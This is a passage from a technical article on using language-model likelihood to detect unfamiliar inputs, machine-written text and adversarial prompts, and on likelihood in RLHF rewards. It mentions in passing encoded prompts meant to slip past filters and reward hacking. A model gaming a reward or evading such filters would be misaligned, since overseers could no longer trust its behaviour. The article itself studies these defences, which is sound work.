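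The same method raised the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers from 0.095 to 0.931, although the problem there was complexity. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's identity shows why. If both models score inputs from the same distribution q, each average contains −H(q), and subtraction removes it:

average LLR(x) = KL(q ‖ p₀) − KL(q ‖ p)

Subtracting a background model's log-likelihood can correct for training frequency, complexity or both, so better detection afterwards does not show that frequency was the problem.

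### Subtracting the size of a compressed file

Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity without training a second model. They compress each image with ordinary software that loses no information, such as PNG, and subtract its compressed size, L(x), from its negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high score means that the input is probably out of distribution. In an example with invented figures, if the model uses 2.4 bits per dimension for a house number and the compressor uses 2.0, the score is 0.4. If the model uses 3.5 bits for a photograph and the compressor uses 4.5, the score is −1.0. The house number is now the more suspicious of the two, because a general-purpose compressor stored it in fewer bits than a model trained on photographs did.

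This is also a likelihood ratio. Compressing a file to B bits amounts to assigning it a probability of 2^(−B), so the compressor acts as a background model for images in general.

The table shows AUROCs for two models trained on CIFAR-10, before and after the correction.

| Images to detect | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
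| Flat colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Other kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Varied photographs (TinyImageNet) | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

The correction helped most where complexity had caused the most detection errors. It made little difference to PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the training set but show different subjects, and it made detection slightly worse on TinyImageNet. After correcting for complexity, detection still depends on distinguishing the subjects of similar photographs, which these models do poorly.

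Serrà and colleagues suggest using other compressors for other kinds of data, including text. A text compressor would correct for repetition but much less for training frequency. A standard compressor starts with no information about English, so it needs about as many bits for "kettle" as for "samovar". Subtracting the compressed file size would therefore leave most of the penalty for the rarer word.

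### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent

A language model trained on a broad collection of text is a more natural background for text. Companies often take such a pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own documents. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use both versions:

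S(x) = log p_pretrained(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x)

A high score means that fine-tuning barely raised the text's probability, or lowered it, so the text is probably unlike the company's documents. The two models share a tokenizer and most of what they learned about word frequencies. If "samovar" is equally improbable under both, it doesn't affect the difference.

The table gives AUROCs for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. For spam, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it only on legitimate messages.

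| Familiar text | Text to detect | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to a voice assistant | Requests of other types | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests in 150 categories | Requests outside those categories | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Legitimate email (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
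| Legitimate email (SpamAssassin) | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Legitimate text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 0.008 in the first row to length, although it resembles the house-number failure. Newsgroup posts are much longer than sentences from reviews, so their total log-likelihoods are lower. Averaging over tokens might have fixed much of the problem without a second model, so the jump to 1.000 is weak evidence of a word-frequency effect.

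On text messages, the ratio did worse than likelihood alone. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters. These misspellings are also rare in the pretrained model's data, so subtracting its score removes some of the evidence that a message is spam. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the second model on spam, the AUROC rose to 1.000. That version needs examples of what it is meant to detect, which a developer facing a new kind of input won't have.

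The ratio also did poorly on short questions. Zhang and colleagues used a model fine-tuned for mathematics to try to detect general-knowledge questions from a reading test. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.21, so it usually ranked the general questions as more familiar than the mathematical ones. They then had the fine-tuned model write an answer and scored that too. Such a model tends to give strange answers outside its subject, such as calculating a percentage when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants. The ratio for the answer, given the question, had an AUROC of 0.74. But with a legal model on the same reading test, that version scored only 0.39, while the ratio for the answer alone scored 0.91. A developer would have to test which version suits a particular model.

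None of these experiments compared dialects. If fine-tuning doesn't change how the model handles a dialect, the parent's score would cancel the dialect penalty. But fine-tuning on standard English alone could make dialect text less probable than under the parent, and that drop would make the text look less familiar under the ratio.

### Log entries that are rare but normal

Computers log events such as opened files and visited websites, and security teams search the logs for signs of an attack. Most entries are harmless, but some harmless ones are rare. For example, a yearly software update may run a command that appears at no other time, and a perplexity threshold would flag it.

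Scoring a log entry given the entries before it can help distinguish rare but routine commands from attacks. Suppose that a command makes up one in a million log entries, but one in 20 of the entries that follow the start of an update. Its negative log probability is 13.8 nats without context and 3.0 nats right after an update starts. If an attacker runs the same command at another time, the score stays near 13.8. The command's overall frequency is the same in both cases, and only its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the preceding entries changes.

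Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) built a detector on this principle in *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*. It scores each log entry by its perplexity under a small language model trained only on harmless logs. A second network condenses the preceding entries into a few extra tokens, which the language model receives before the entry. The researchers tested the detector on ten sets of logs containing simulated attacks, with about 3.2 million entries in total, and varied how many preceding entries it could use.

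| Earlier entries used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.866 |
| 1 | 0.886 |
| 5 | 0.872 |
| 9 | 0.871 |

Adding one earlier entry as context helped slightly, and adding more helped less. Otsu and colleagues suggest that compressing a longer history into a fixed number of tokens obscures useful details. Attacks tend to come in bursts, so a separate step smoothed the scores over neighbouring entries, which raised the average from 0.889 to 0.929. These averages cover all entries, so they don't show whether context reduced false alarms on rare but harmless ones.

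On one of the ten sets, the full detector gave harmless entries higher perplexity than attacks. Otsu and colleagues attribute this to many harmless entries of a kind that appeared in no other set, and so not in the training data. A model can't use context to predict an entry if it has never seen what normally precedes that entry. The AUROC on this set was 0.254, but the paper lists it as 0.746 because the authors subtract any value below 0.5 from 1. A security team could do the same only if it already knew which entries were attacks. With the original value, the full detector's average AUROC falls from 0.929 to 0.880.

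### Whether a density can define an anomaly

All these corrections are based on the assumption that likelihood contains the right information and only needs adjustment. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes estimating the density of the training data as, in theory, the best possible way to detect out-of-distribution inputs, and says the difficulty is in making the estimate. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that even a perfect estimate would not be enough.

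Their argument concerns continuous data, for which a model gives a probability density, or probability per unit of volume. That volume depends on how we describe the data. Suppose darts land evenly all over a round board with a radius of 1. We could record each dart's distance r from the centre, or we could record r² or r³, which contain the same information. The density of r is lowest at the centre, because few darts land very close to it, so a dart in the bullseye looks like an anomaly. The density of r² is the same everywhere, so no dart stands out. The density of r³ is highest at the centre, so darts near the rim look the most unusual.

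In general, if an invertible function f changes the description from x to f(x), the density becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det f′(x)|

where the denominator is the factor by which f stretches the space around x. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for practically any ranking of the inputs one might want, some invertible change of description produces densities in that order. They conclude that a density says nothing about anomalies until someone justifies the choice of description.

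Ordinary changes of format can also have large effects on scores. Dauncey and colleagues calculated how the scores of 20 CIFAR-10 photographs would change if each pixel were recorded as hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue. The shifts ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. By comparison, the gap between photographs and house numbers in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment was 1.08.

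The stretching argument does not apply directly to text, because text consists of separate tokens that have probabilities rather than densities. However, Le Lan and Dinh point to a similar problem. The probabilities depend on how people choose to divide text into tokens and which strings they treat as the same. Splitting "buildin'" into three tokens had this kind of effect.

A likelihood ratio avoids the problem with densities because the stretching factor is the same for both models and cancels. However, the developer must choose a background distribution, which Le Lan and Dinh describe as an explicit guess about how the anomalies are distributed. Zhang and Wischik reply that the ratio is the principled method and that plain likelihood is a special case of it, with a background that is the same for every input. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other test catches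 more out-of-distribution inputs at the same false positive rate, but only if the background model matches the inputs that actually arrive.

The ratio can also be turned into a probability if one knows how common out-of-distribution inputs are. If they make up a share α of all inputs, and an input is R times as probable under their distribution as under the familiar one, then

P(out of distribution | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α)/(αR))

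If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar (α = 1%) and the likelihood ratio favors unfamiliarity by 50 to 1 (R = 50), the probability that the input is unfamiliar is only 34%. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, an input can still be probably familiar despite a high ratio.

Another reply, from Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, is that unfamiliar images score highly because of errors in the estimated density. But they also prove that no method can guarantee results better than chance without assumptions about which out-of-distribution inputs matter, which supports Le Lan and Dinh's main point. The errors are also hard to measure because, as *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) notes, nobody knows the true entropy of a set of photographs, so a developer can't check whether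 a model's divergence from them is close to zero.

Other researchers keep a single model but change the test. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes flagging inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with low likelihood. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a different coin. This test can catch house numbers, but it misses unfamiliar inputs with ordinary likelihood, and it still depends on how the data is represented. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) adds a second threshold, based on the number of independent ways an image could vary slightly and remain plausible under the model. Simple images have few such ways to vary, so the model may give them a high density and still almost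 never generate them.

Dauncey and colleagues use gradients, much as Yang did to compare dialects. They measure how strongly each input would change the model's weights if the model trained on it, and in most of their tests this worked better than the typicality test. These gradients don't depend on the description, because the stretching factor doesn't involve the weights. They also point out that Ren and colleagues' ratio may not be fully independent of it in practice. Replacing pixels with random colours requires deciding which colours are equally likely, and that depends on the colour system. (With four DNA letters, the choice is less arbitrary.)

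The choice of background model can determine whether the detector flags a dialect. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a chatbot on customers' questions in standard English, and someone asks about a lost card in Nigerian Pidgin. If the background model has also seen little Pidgin, both models will penalize the question similarly, and the ratio will mostly reflect its subject, which is familiar. If the background model has learned Pidgin well, it will predict the question much better than the bank's model, and the detector will flag it. Flagging the question is useful if the chatbot misunderstands Pidgin but otherwise hinders the customer needlessly, so the bank would have to check the chatbot's answers to Pidgin questions before choosing a background model.

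## Flagging machine-written and adversarial text

The bank's detector only checks whether a question resembles the ones its chatbot can answer. Two other kinds of detector use likelihood to infer where a text came from. Detectors of machine-written text flag low perplexity, and filters for adversarial prompts flag high perplexity.

Anything that changes the perplexity of harmless writing therefore has opposite effects on detectors of machine-written text and on prompt filters. Since African American English had higher perplexity than standard English in Yang's matched texts, a detector should be less likely to flag someone who writes in the dialect, while a filter should be more likely to block them. The reverse should be true for someone who writes plain sentences in common words.

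### English learners and common words

The best-known evidence of that problem comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven widely used detectors on two sets of human-written essays. One set was 91 TOEFL (Test of English as a Foreign Language) essays from a Chinese educational forum, and the other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders. In the published version, the average false positive rate was 61.3% for the TOEFL essays and 5.1% for the American ones. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

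The two groups differed in age, subject and purpose as well as first language. To test the effect of vocabulary more directly, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT simplify the word choices in the American essays, as if a non-native speaker had written them. Perplexity fell, and the false positive rate rose from about 5% to 57%. Some of the increase could have come from the essays now being partly machine-written. But when ChatGPT gave the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, the detectors flagged fewer of them, so word choice probably mattered more.

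They found a difference in the same direction among researchers. In 1,574 machine-learning conference papers submitted before ChatGPT's release and later accepted, abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, though this evidence is weaker (p = 0.035). *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review about medical students, reports a gap close to the original one. Across six experiments, the median false positive rate was 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native writers.

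### Errors pull the other way

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech and got the opposite result. They used a small Llama model to compute each essay's average surprisal, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. They call this entropy, but it differs from the predictive entropy that Yang measured. They left out each text's first 50 tokens, so their figures should exclude most of the source prior.

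Essays by 450 learners of Czech averaged 3.48 nats per token (a perplexity of about 32), compared with 3.19 (about 24) for 450 essays by native schoolchildren. Among 29 advanced learners and 29 older native pupils, the averages were 2.97 and 2.85, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Al Ali and colleagues attribute the reversal to the learners' mistakes, which raised perplexity more than the learners' limited vocabulary lowered it. Czech words take many more endings than English words do, which gives learners more chances to make mistakes.

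Both effects fit the identity in which a token's log probability is the sum of a word-frequency term and its PMI with the context. Common words raise the frequency term. A wrong ending lowers the PMI because the word no longer fits the sentence, and a misspelling can break a common word into rare tokens. Learners may also use phrases that are rare in the training data, which adds to the estimation gap. These errors and rare phrases lower the log probability, counteracting the increase from common words.

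For example, suppose a learner's plain vocabulary lowers average surprisal by 0.4 nats per token in a 400-token essay, and each mistake adds 8 nats to the total. With 20 mistakes, the essay's average surprisal matches a native speaker's. With 10 mistakes it is 0.2 nats per token lower, and with 40 it is 0.4 higher. A learner who corrects mistakes without widening their vocabulary would therefore look increasingly like a machine. The Czech figures are consistent with this, since advanced learners had much lower surprisal than the larger group, although their vocabularies had presumably grown too.

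### What a single threshold does to two groups

Al Ali and colleagues also scored Liang's English essays with their Llama model. The TOEFL essays had a mean surprisal of 2.50 and a standard deviation of 0.39. For the American essays, the mean was 2.99 and the standard deviation 0.44. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the share of essays below a threshold t is

share flagged = Φ((t − mean) / standard deviation)

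where Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its mean. Suppose a detector flags every essay with an average surprisal below 2.3, which is a perplexity of about 10.

- TOEFL essays: (2.3 − 2.50) / 0.39 = −0.51, so the detector flags about 30%.
- American essays: (2.3 − 2.99) / 0.44 = −1.57, so it flags about 6%.

People wrote all of these essays, so every flag is a false positive. The means differ by only half a nat, but the non-native writers' false positive rate is five times as high as the American pupils'. Lowering the threshold to 1.89 would cut the non-native writers' rate to 6% and the American pupils' to 0.6%, raising the ratio to nearly ten to one. The detector would also catch less machine-written text.

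The different rates also make a flag weaker evidence of machine writing for the TOEFL group than for the American group. Suppose that 10% of the essays in each group are machine-written and the detector catches 80% of them. At the original threshold, a flagged essay has a 60% chance of being machine-written if it comes from the American group, but only a 23% chance if it comes from the TOEFL group.

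The Czech data show a similar problem with genres. The table applies the same invented threshold of 2.3 to the means and standard deviations that Al Ali and colleagues report, and again assumes normal distributions. GPT-4o wrote the machine versions.

| Czech text | Mean surprisal, human | Human texts flagged | Mean surprisal, machine | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, magazines and books | 3.30 | under 0.1% | 2.14 | 71% |
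| Online news | 2.82 | 7% | 1.89 | 99% |
| Wikipedia | 2.40 | 37% | 1.67 | nearly all |
| Thesis abstracts, 2020–2021 | 2.34 | 46% | – | – |

In each genre with both human and machine-written text, the machine-written text scored clearly lower. But a threshold chosen for books and magazines would flag more than a third of human-written Wikipedia articles. Al Ali and colleagues think Wikipedia and online news scored low because the Llama model had trained on those kinds of text. If so, human writing can be flagged as machine-written because similar text is common in the training data. Encyclopedia articles also have a regular structure, so they might still score lower than books and magazines with a model that had never trained on Wikipedia.

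### Genre, language and length

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DETECTRL-X*, provide a larger test of whether thresholds carry over. They collected human-written texts in eight languages and six genres, all published before 2022, and had four commercial models write counterparts from one-sentence summaries. They then computed average log-likelihood per token with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The overall means were −2.24 for human texts and −1.83 for machine texts. (An appendix gives the rule backwards, describing low likelihood as a sign of machine authorship, but these averages show the usual direction.)

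They also report the threshold that worked best on some kinds of text. The rates below are estimates from their means and standard deviations, assuming normal distributions.

| Threshold chosen for | Applied to | Human texts flagged | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | Academic writing | 29% | 85% |
| Academic writing | General web text | 65% | 83% |
| English | English | 34% | 71% |
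| English | Chinese | 39% | 55% |
| 512-token texts | 512-token texts | 28% | 68% |
| 512-token texts | 64-token texts | 13% | 24% |

The detector's false positive rate is more than twice as high on web text as on academic writing, though it catches about as many machine texts in both. The machine versions had similar likelihoods in both genres, but human web text was much more predictable than human academic writing.

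Short texts cause the opposite error. Human texts scored an average of −2.94 at 64 tokens and −2.24 at 512, probably because a larger share of a short text's tokens have little context before them. Scores also varied about twice as much at 64 tokens. A threshold chosen for long texts therefore flags fewer short human texts but misses three-quarters of short machine texts.

Even the matched thresholds perform poorly. Calculated from the overall means and standard deviations, the AUROC for separating machine from human writing is about 0.77. The same calculation on Al Ali and colleagues' English figures gives 0.80 for separating TOEFL essays from American pupils' essays. The studies used different models and texts, so the comparison is rough, but average likelihood seems to separate the two groups of human writers about as well as it separates humans from machines.

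Wu and colleagues also had a model polish the human texts without changing their meaning or length. The polished texts had an average log-likelihood of −1.83, the same as fully machine-written ones. A school that allows AI polishing but forbids AI-generated essays could not enforce that rule with a likelihood score. Formulaic human writing can also cause errors. In one example, the detector flagged a page of formal acknowledgements written by a person, which scored −1.79, above the machine average.

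### The same manuscript before and after editing

Comparisons between groups of writers don't show how much of the difference comes from their language and how much from their subjects. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) kept the author and content the same. They ran 13 detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native English writers, mostly academic papers and application essays, and on versions of those documents corrected by native-speaking editors at a commercial service. The editors could use AI tools to catch mechanical errors but not to rewrite sentences.

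Park and colleagues treated documents from 2018 to 2022 as human-written and found false positive rates ranging from 0% to 100%. A detector based on raw log-likelihood flagged 99.8% of the original documents, while Binoculars, which divides one likelihood-based quantity by another, flagged almost none. These extremes may reflect the thresholds more than the detectors, because the study converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without calibrating the individual detectors. It also included no machine-written texts, so it can't show whether a detector with no false positives would have caught any.

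Professional editing slightly raised the machine score from raw log-likelihood, and the increase tended to be larger for documents with more editing (rank correlation 0.29). Editing therefore made human writing look more machine-written, whereas a more native vocabulary made it look less so in Liang's experiment.

The two results are compatible if the editors mainly removed errors and awkward phrasing. In a sample of 6,000 pairs, the ratio of distinct words to total words rose only from 0.407 to 0.412, so the editors hardly widened the vocabulary. This explanation is an inference, because Park and colleagues did not measure how much each kind of correction changed perplexity.

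The same edits had opposite effects on other detectors. MAGE, a classifier trained on examples of human and machine writing, flagged 16.7% of the originals and 7.6% of the edited versions. Fast-DetectGPT, which compares a text's likelihood with the likelihoods of alternative wordings, flagged 25.2% of the originals and 31.6% of the edited versions. Another table in the paper gives somewhat different sizes for these changes, but the same directions. An author who paid for editing could therefore become more or less likely to be accused, depending on which detector a journal used.

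### Dividing by cross-perplexity

Raw perplexity can also misclassify machine-written text when the prompt is unusual, a weakness Binoculars was designed to address. If someone asks a chatbot for a story about a capybara who studies astronomy, the story may have high perplexity because its subject is odd, even though every sentence is typical of a chatbot. The detector scores the story without the request that made this subject likely.

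Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs with Binoculars*, therefore compare a text's perplexity with how unpredictable two similar models expect it to be. For a text of n tokens, with p₁ and p₂ as the two models' probabilities, the score is

B = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

log perplexity = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p₁(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

log cross-perplexity = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v | earlier tokens) · log p₂(v | earlier tokens)

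The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Cross-perplexity measures the second model's average surprisal if the first model picked the next token at each point. It depends on the earlier text but not on the token that actually comes next. A low B means that the author's choices were more predictable than this baseline for the context, which counts as evidence of machine authorship.

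The ratio B can separate texts that have the same raw perplexity. In an invented example, a capybara story and a human letter about an ordinary subject both have a log perplexity of 3.0. The models' probabilities imply that the story's next tokens will be hard to predict, so its log cross-perplexity is 3.6 and B is 0.83. The letter's log cross-perplexity is 2.7, so B is 1.11.

The division corrects for an unpredictable context much better than for the rarity of the chosen word. In the sentence about boiling water, the models' predictions just before the noun are the same whether the author writes "kettle" or "samovar", so the rarer word raises log perplexity from 2.44 to 3.36 but doesn't change cross-perplexity at that point. If log cross-perplexity averages 2.8 in both sentences, B is 0.87 with "kettle" and 1.20 with "samovar". A writer who prefers common words would still look more like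 a machine. A likelihood ratio would instead cancel any penalty for rare words that both models shared.

Memorised text remains a problem too. Suppose both models have memorised a famous passage so well that they give each correct token a probability of 0.99 and spread the remaining 0.01 evenly over 100 other tokens. The log perplexity is 0.010. The log cross-perplexity is 0.102, because it also includes the small chance of a very surprising token. B is then about 0.1, which would be strong evidence of machine authorship under the usual interpretation. Memorisation lowers both quantities, but it lowers perplexity much more. Hans and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use the US Constitution as an example.

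Binoculars did better than raw likelihood in Wu and colleagues' tests but was far from reliable. They set thresholds to give a 1% false positive rate on training data and reported F1, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. If the false positive rate stayed at 1% on the test data, their figures imply that Binoculars caught about 30% of machine-written texts and raw log-likelihood about 5%.

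### Bias that perplexity does not explain

Many newer detectors learn from labelled examples instead of applying a threshold to likelihood. Al Ali and colleagues tested three of these in Czech: one that used word counts, a fine-tuned Czech language model called RobeCzech, and a commercial service called Plagramme. The table gives their false positive rates.

| Texts | Word counts | RobeCzech | Plagramme |
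|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 8.7% | 32.6% | 2.0% |
| Native schoolchildren | 6.2% | 37.7% | 1.0% |
| Advanced learners | 24.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| Older native pupils | 24.1% | 66.2% | 3.5% |
| Thesis abstracts, 2020–2021 | 80.2% | 35.0% | 4.0% |

None of the detectors was consistently worse for learners. Two of them performed badly on text unlike their training data, so a lack of bias did not make them safe to use. The advanced groups had only 29 essays each, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

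When human and machine texts were analyzed separately, the average correlation between the detectors' outputs and surprisal was at most 0.2 in absolute value. This supports Al Ali and colleagues' conclusion that detectors can work without relying on perplexity. Plagramme wrongly flagged few Czech texts of any kind, but it missed 35% of those written by a large Llama model.

An earlier version of the RobeCzech detector seemed biased against learners, correctly classifying 52.4% of their essays and 71.6% of the native pupils'. Al Ali and colleagues traced the gap to non-breaking spaces, an invisible formatting character that appeared only in the native pupils' files. When these were replaced with ordinary spaces, accuracy on the native essays fell to 42.4%. Differences in how texts were typed or stored can therefore distort a test of group bias.

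A smaller gap remained in English. Plagramme flagged 23.1% of Liang's TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its outputs barely correlated with surprisal on these essays, so something other than perplexity probably caused the difference.

In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) found a smaller gap that perplexity also fails to explain. They compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and from general forums with similar personal stories. A classifier that OpenAI had trained to recognise GPT-2's writing flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Because the posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, they repeated the test with exactly 300 words from each longer post, and the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

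Average perplexity was only slightly higher in the posts from autism forums than in the other group. A perplexity threshold therefore probably would not produce this gap, and correcting perplexity for word frequency would not remove it. The forum is only a rough guide to whether an author is autistic, and the groups wrote about different subjects. Some of the newer posts may also have been machine-written. The result is a reason to test trained classifiers for group differences, but it doesn't show what in the writing caused this gap.

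### Ordinary prompts that look like attacks

Prompt filters have the opposite problem, since they flag text for being too improbable. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to score prompts containing attack strings and found extremely high perplexity. They then scored many kinds of ordinary prompts and concluded that false positives were a serious problem for a filter using perplexity alone. A small classifier using both perplexity and token count resolved the false positives in their tests and still caught most of the attacks.

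Length probably helps because short texts can have high perplexity by chance. Wu and colleagues' figures for human writing imply that, under a normal distribution, a limit of 3.5 nats per token would block about 25% of their 64-token texts but fewer than 0.2% of their 512-token texts. A classifier that knows the length can allow higher perplexity in a short prompt.

Jain and colleagues set their threshold so that every plain harmful request would pass. Those requests were short, clearly worded English sentences, and many legitimate prompts are less conventional. The filter blocked roughly one in ten ordinary requests from a standard set of test instructions, which they considered too many for practical use. They suggested sending high-perplexity prompts for further checks instead of rejecting them.

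A filter with a low average false positive rate could still block one group of users far more often than others. Suppose a filter blocks 1% of prompts in standard English, and average surprisal per prompt has a standard deviation of 0.42 nats, as in Wu and colleagues' longer human texts. If a dialect adds 0.56 nats per token, the average gap in Yang's reasoning problems, the filter would block about 16% of prompts in that dialect. If one user in a hundred writes in it, the overall rate would rise from 1% to 1.15%.

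In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) tried to detect prompts encoded to hide their meaning, without using a language model. Their filter divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. This ratio is lower for encoded text because it breaks into short pieces, while ordinary English contains many strings common enough to have their own tokens. The best thresholds were between 2.7 and 2.9 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer.

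The test used about 20,000 ordinary English prompts and 100,000 encoded ones. Perplexity from three small models did not clearly separate them, but characters per token did, with 99.7% to 99.9% accuracy. Because there were five encoded prompts for every ordinary one, an accuracy of 99.8% could still mean a false positive rate of up to 1.2%. The thresholds were also chosen on the same data used to measure accuracy.

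The filter's results depend on how common strings were in the tokenizer's training data and on how a language is written. Ordinary Chinese and Arabic prompts also had few characters per token, so the filter could not distinguish them from encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan fixed this by adding GPT-2's tokenizer, which they describe as built for alphanumeric text. It splits many Chinese and Arabic characters into more than one token. When they decoded the tokens separately, the resulting strings had a greater total length than the original prompt. For English and encoded English, the two lengths were equal, so the filter could recognise the other scripts and not apply the English threshold to them.

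This check identifies a prompt's script but not its language. Text in a Latin-alphabet language that was rare in the tokenizer's training data could also break into short tokens, and the second tokenizer might not distinguish it from encoded English. A developer would need to test the filter on ordinary prompts in each such language before relying on it.

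## Likelihood in rewards and automated grading

A prompt filter that misjudges a dialect blocks individual messages, but if the same misjudgment enters a reward, training builds it into the model. Likelihood can enter a reward through the penalty for diverging from the reference policy, or because developers compute the reward from the probability of an answer. It can also enter unintentionally, when the people or models that grade answers give higher scores to familiar text.

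### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot's policy π, meaning its probabilities for all possible answers, to maximise

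average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single answer, the penalty is β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Training normally starts with π equal to π_ref, so the ratio is 1 and the penalty is zero for every answer, however rare its words or dialect. The penalty becomes nonzero only when training changes an answer's probability.

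The reference policy still affects where training ends. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use a standard result for the policy that maximises this objective:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt:

log π_opt(a) − log π_opt(b) = log π_ref(a) − log π_ref(b) + (r(a) − r(b)) / β

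Suppose answer a, in a rare dialect, is 40 nats less likely under the reference policy than answer b, in standard English. If both receive the same reward, answer a remains 40 nats less likely after training. For the two to become equally probable, answer a needs an extra reward of 40β, which is 4 units when β is 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people prefer an answer with a 4-unit advantage 98% of the time.

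Forty nats is not an extreme figure. Yang's base models had an average surprisal 0.56 nats per token higher on African American English problems, and at that rate a 71-token answer would accumulate 40 nats. (Writing the prompt in the dialect should make a dialect answer more likely and reduce the gap.)

But the 4 units apply to one particular answer, and a much smaller reward would get the model to use the dialect. If 0.1% of the reference policy's answers are in the dialect, a bonus of 0.69 for every dialect answer would raise their share to about half, because exp(0.69 / 0.1) is roughly 1,000. The dialect's rarity accounts for 6.9 of the 40 nats. The other 33 arise because a is less probable among dialect answers than b is among standard ones.

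Real training may not reach this optimum, because the model learns only from answers it produces. If b has a probability of one in a billion, an answer 40 nats less likely will almost never come up, so its high reward has no direct effect. The model can still learn from other dialect answers, but these are also scarce at a share of 0.1%.

The formula also doesn't explain why the reference policy gives an answer a low probability. Attributing the 40 nats to the dialect's rarity in the training data is an inference. As before, other explanations are possible, such as tokenization and intrinsic predictability.

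Developers use the penalty partly to limit reward hacking, on the assumption that models close to the starting model are safe. A reward model tends to be most reliable on answers like those it learned from. Lowering β to 0.01 would cut the extra reward the dialect answer needs from 4 units to 0.4, but overrated answers could also become common that much more easily.

However, staying close to the reference policy also preserves its faults. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer to 20% of a certain kind of request, and the reward model scores the harmful answer 0.5 lower than the safe one. At a β of 0.1, the optimal policy gives the harmful answer about 0.2% of the time. If the reward model does not detect the harm when the request is in a dialect, and so scores both answers the same, the share stays at 20% and the penalty for departing from the reference policy is zero.

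### Rewards based on the probability of an answer

When a model reasons through a problem with a checkable answer, a program can give it a reward of 1 or 0. For free-form answers, in several methods from 2025 and 2026, the reward is instead based on the probability that the model being trained assigns to a reference answer after its own reasoning. According to *DARL* (2026), these methods assume that capable models can consistently evaluate their own outputs.

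The methods differ in how they turn the token probabilities into a reward.

| Method | Reward for a piece of reasoning |
|---|---|
| VeriFree | Probability of the whole reference answer |
| RLPR | Average probability of the answer's tokens, minus the same average without the reasoning, limited to between 0 and 1 |
| Log-probability | Log probability of the whole answer, sometimes divided by its number of tokens |
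| NOVER | Rank among several attempts, based on the perplexity of the reference answer |

VeriFree comes from *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025). *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes NOVER in a survey of such methods. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the log probability without dividing it by length.

Word frequency affects these rewards less than one might expect. Training compares several attempts at the same question, and the reference answer is the same in each. If we split its log probability into word frequency and PMI, the frequency term is therefore the same for every attempt and cancels when we subtract one attempt's log-probability reward from another's. Dividing by the reference answer's length doesn't change which attempt wins either. It only changes how much each question counts, since longer reference answers otherwise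 produce larger differences.

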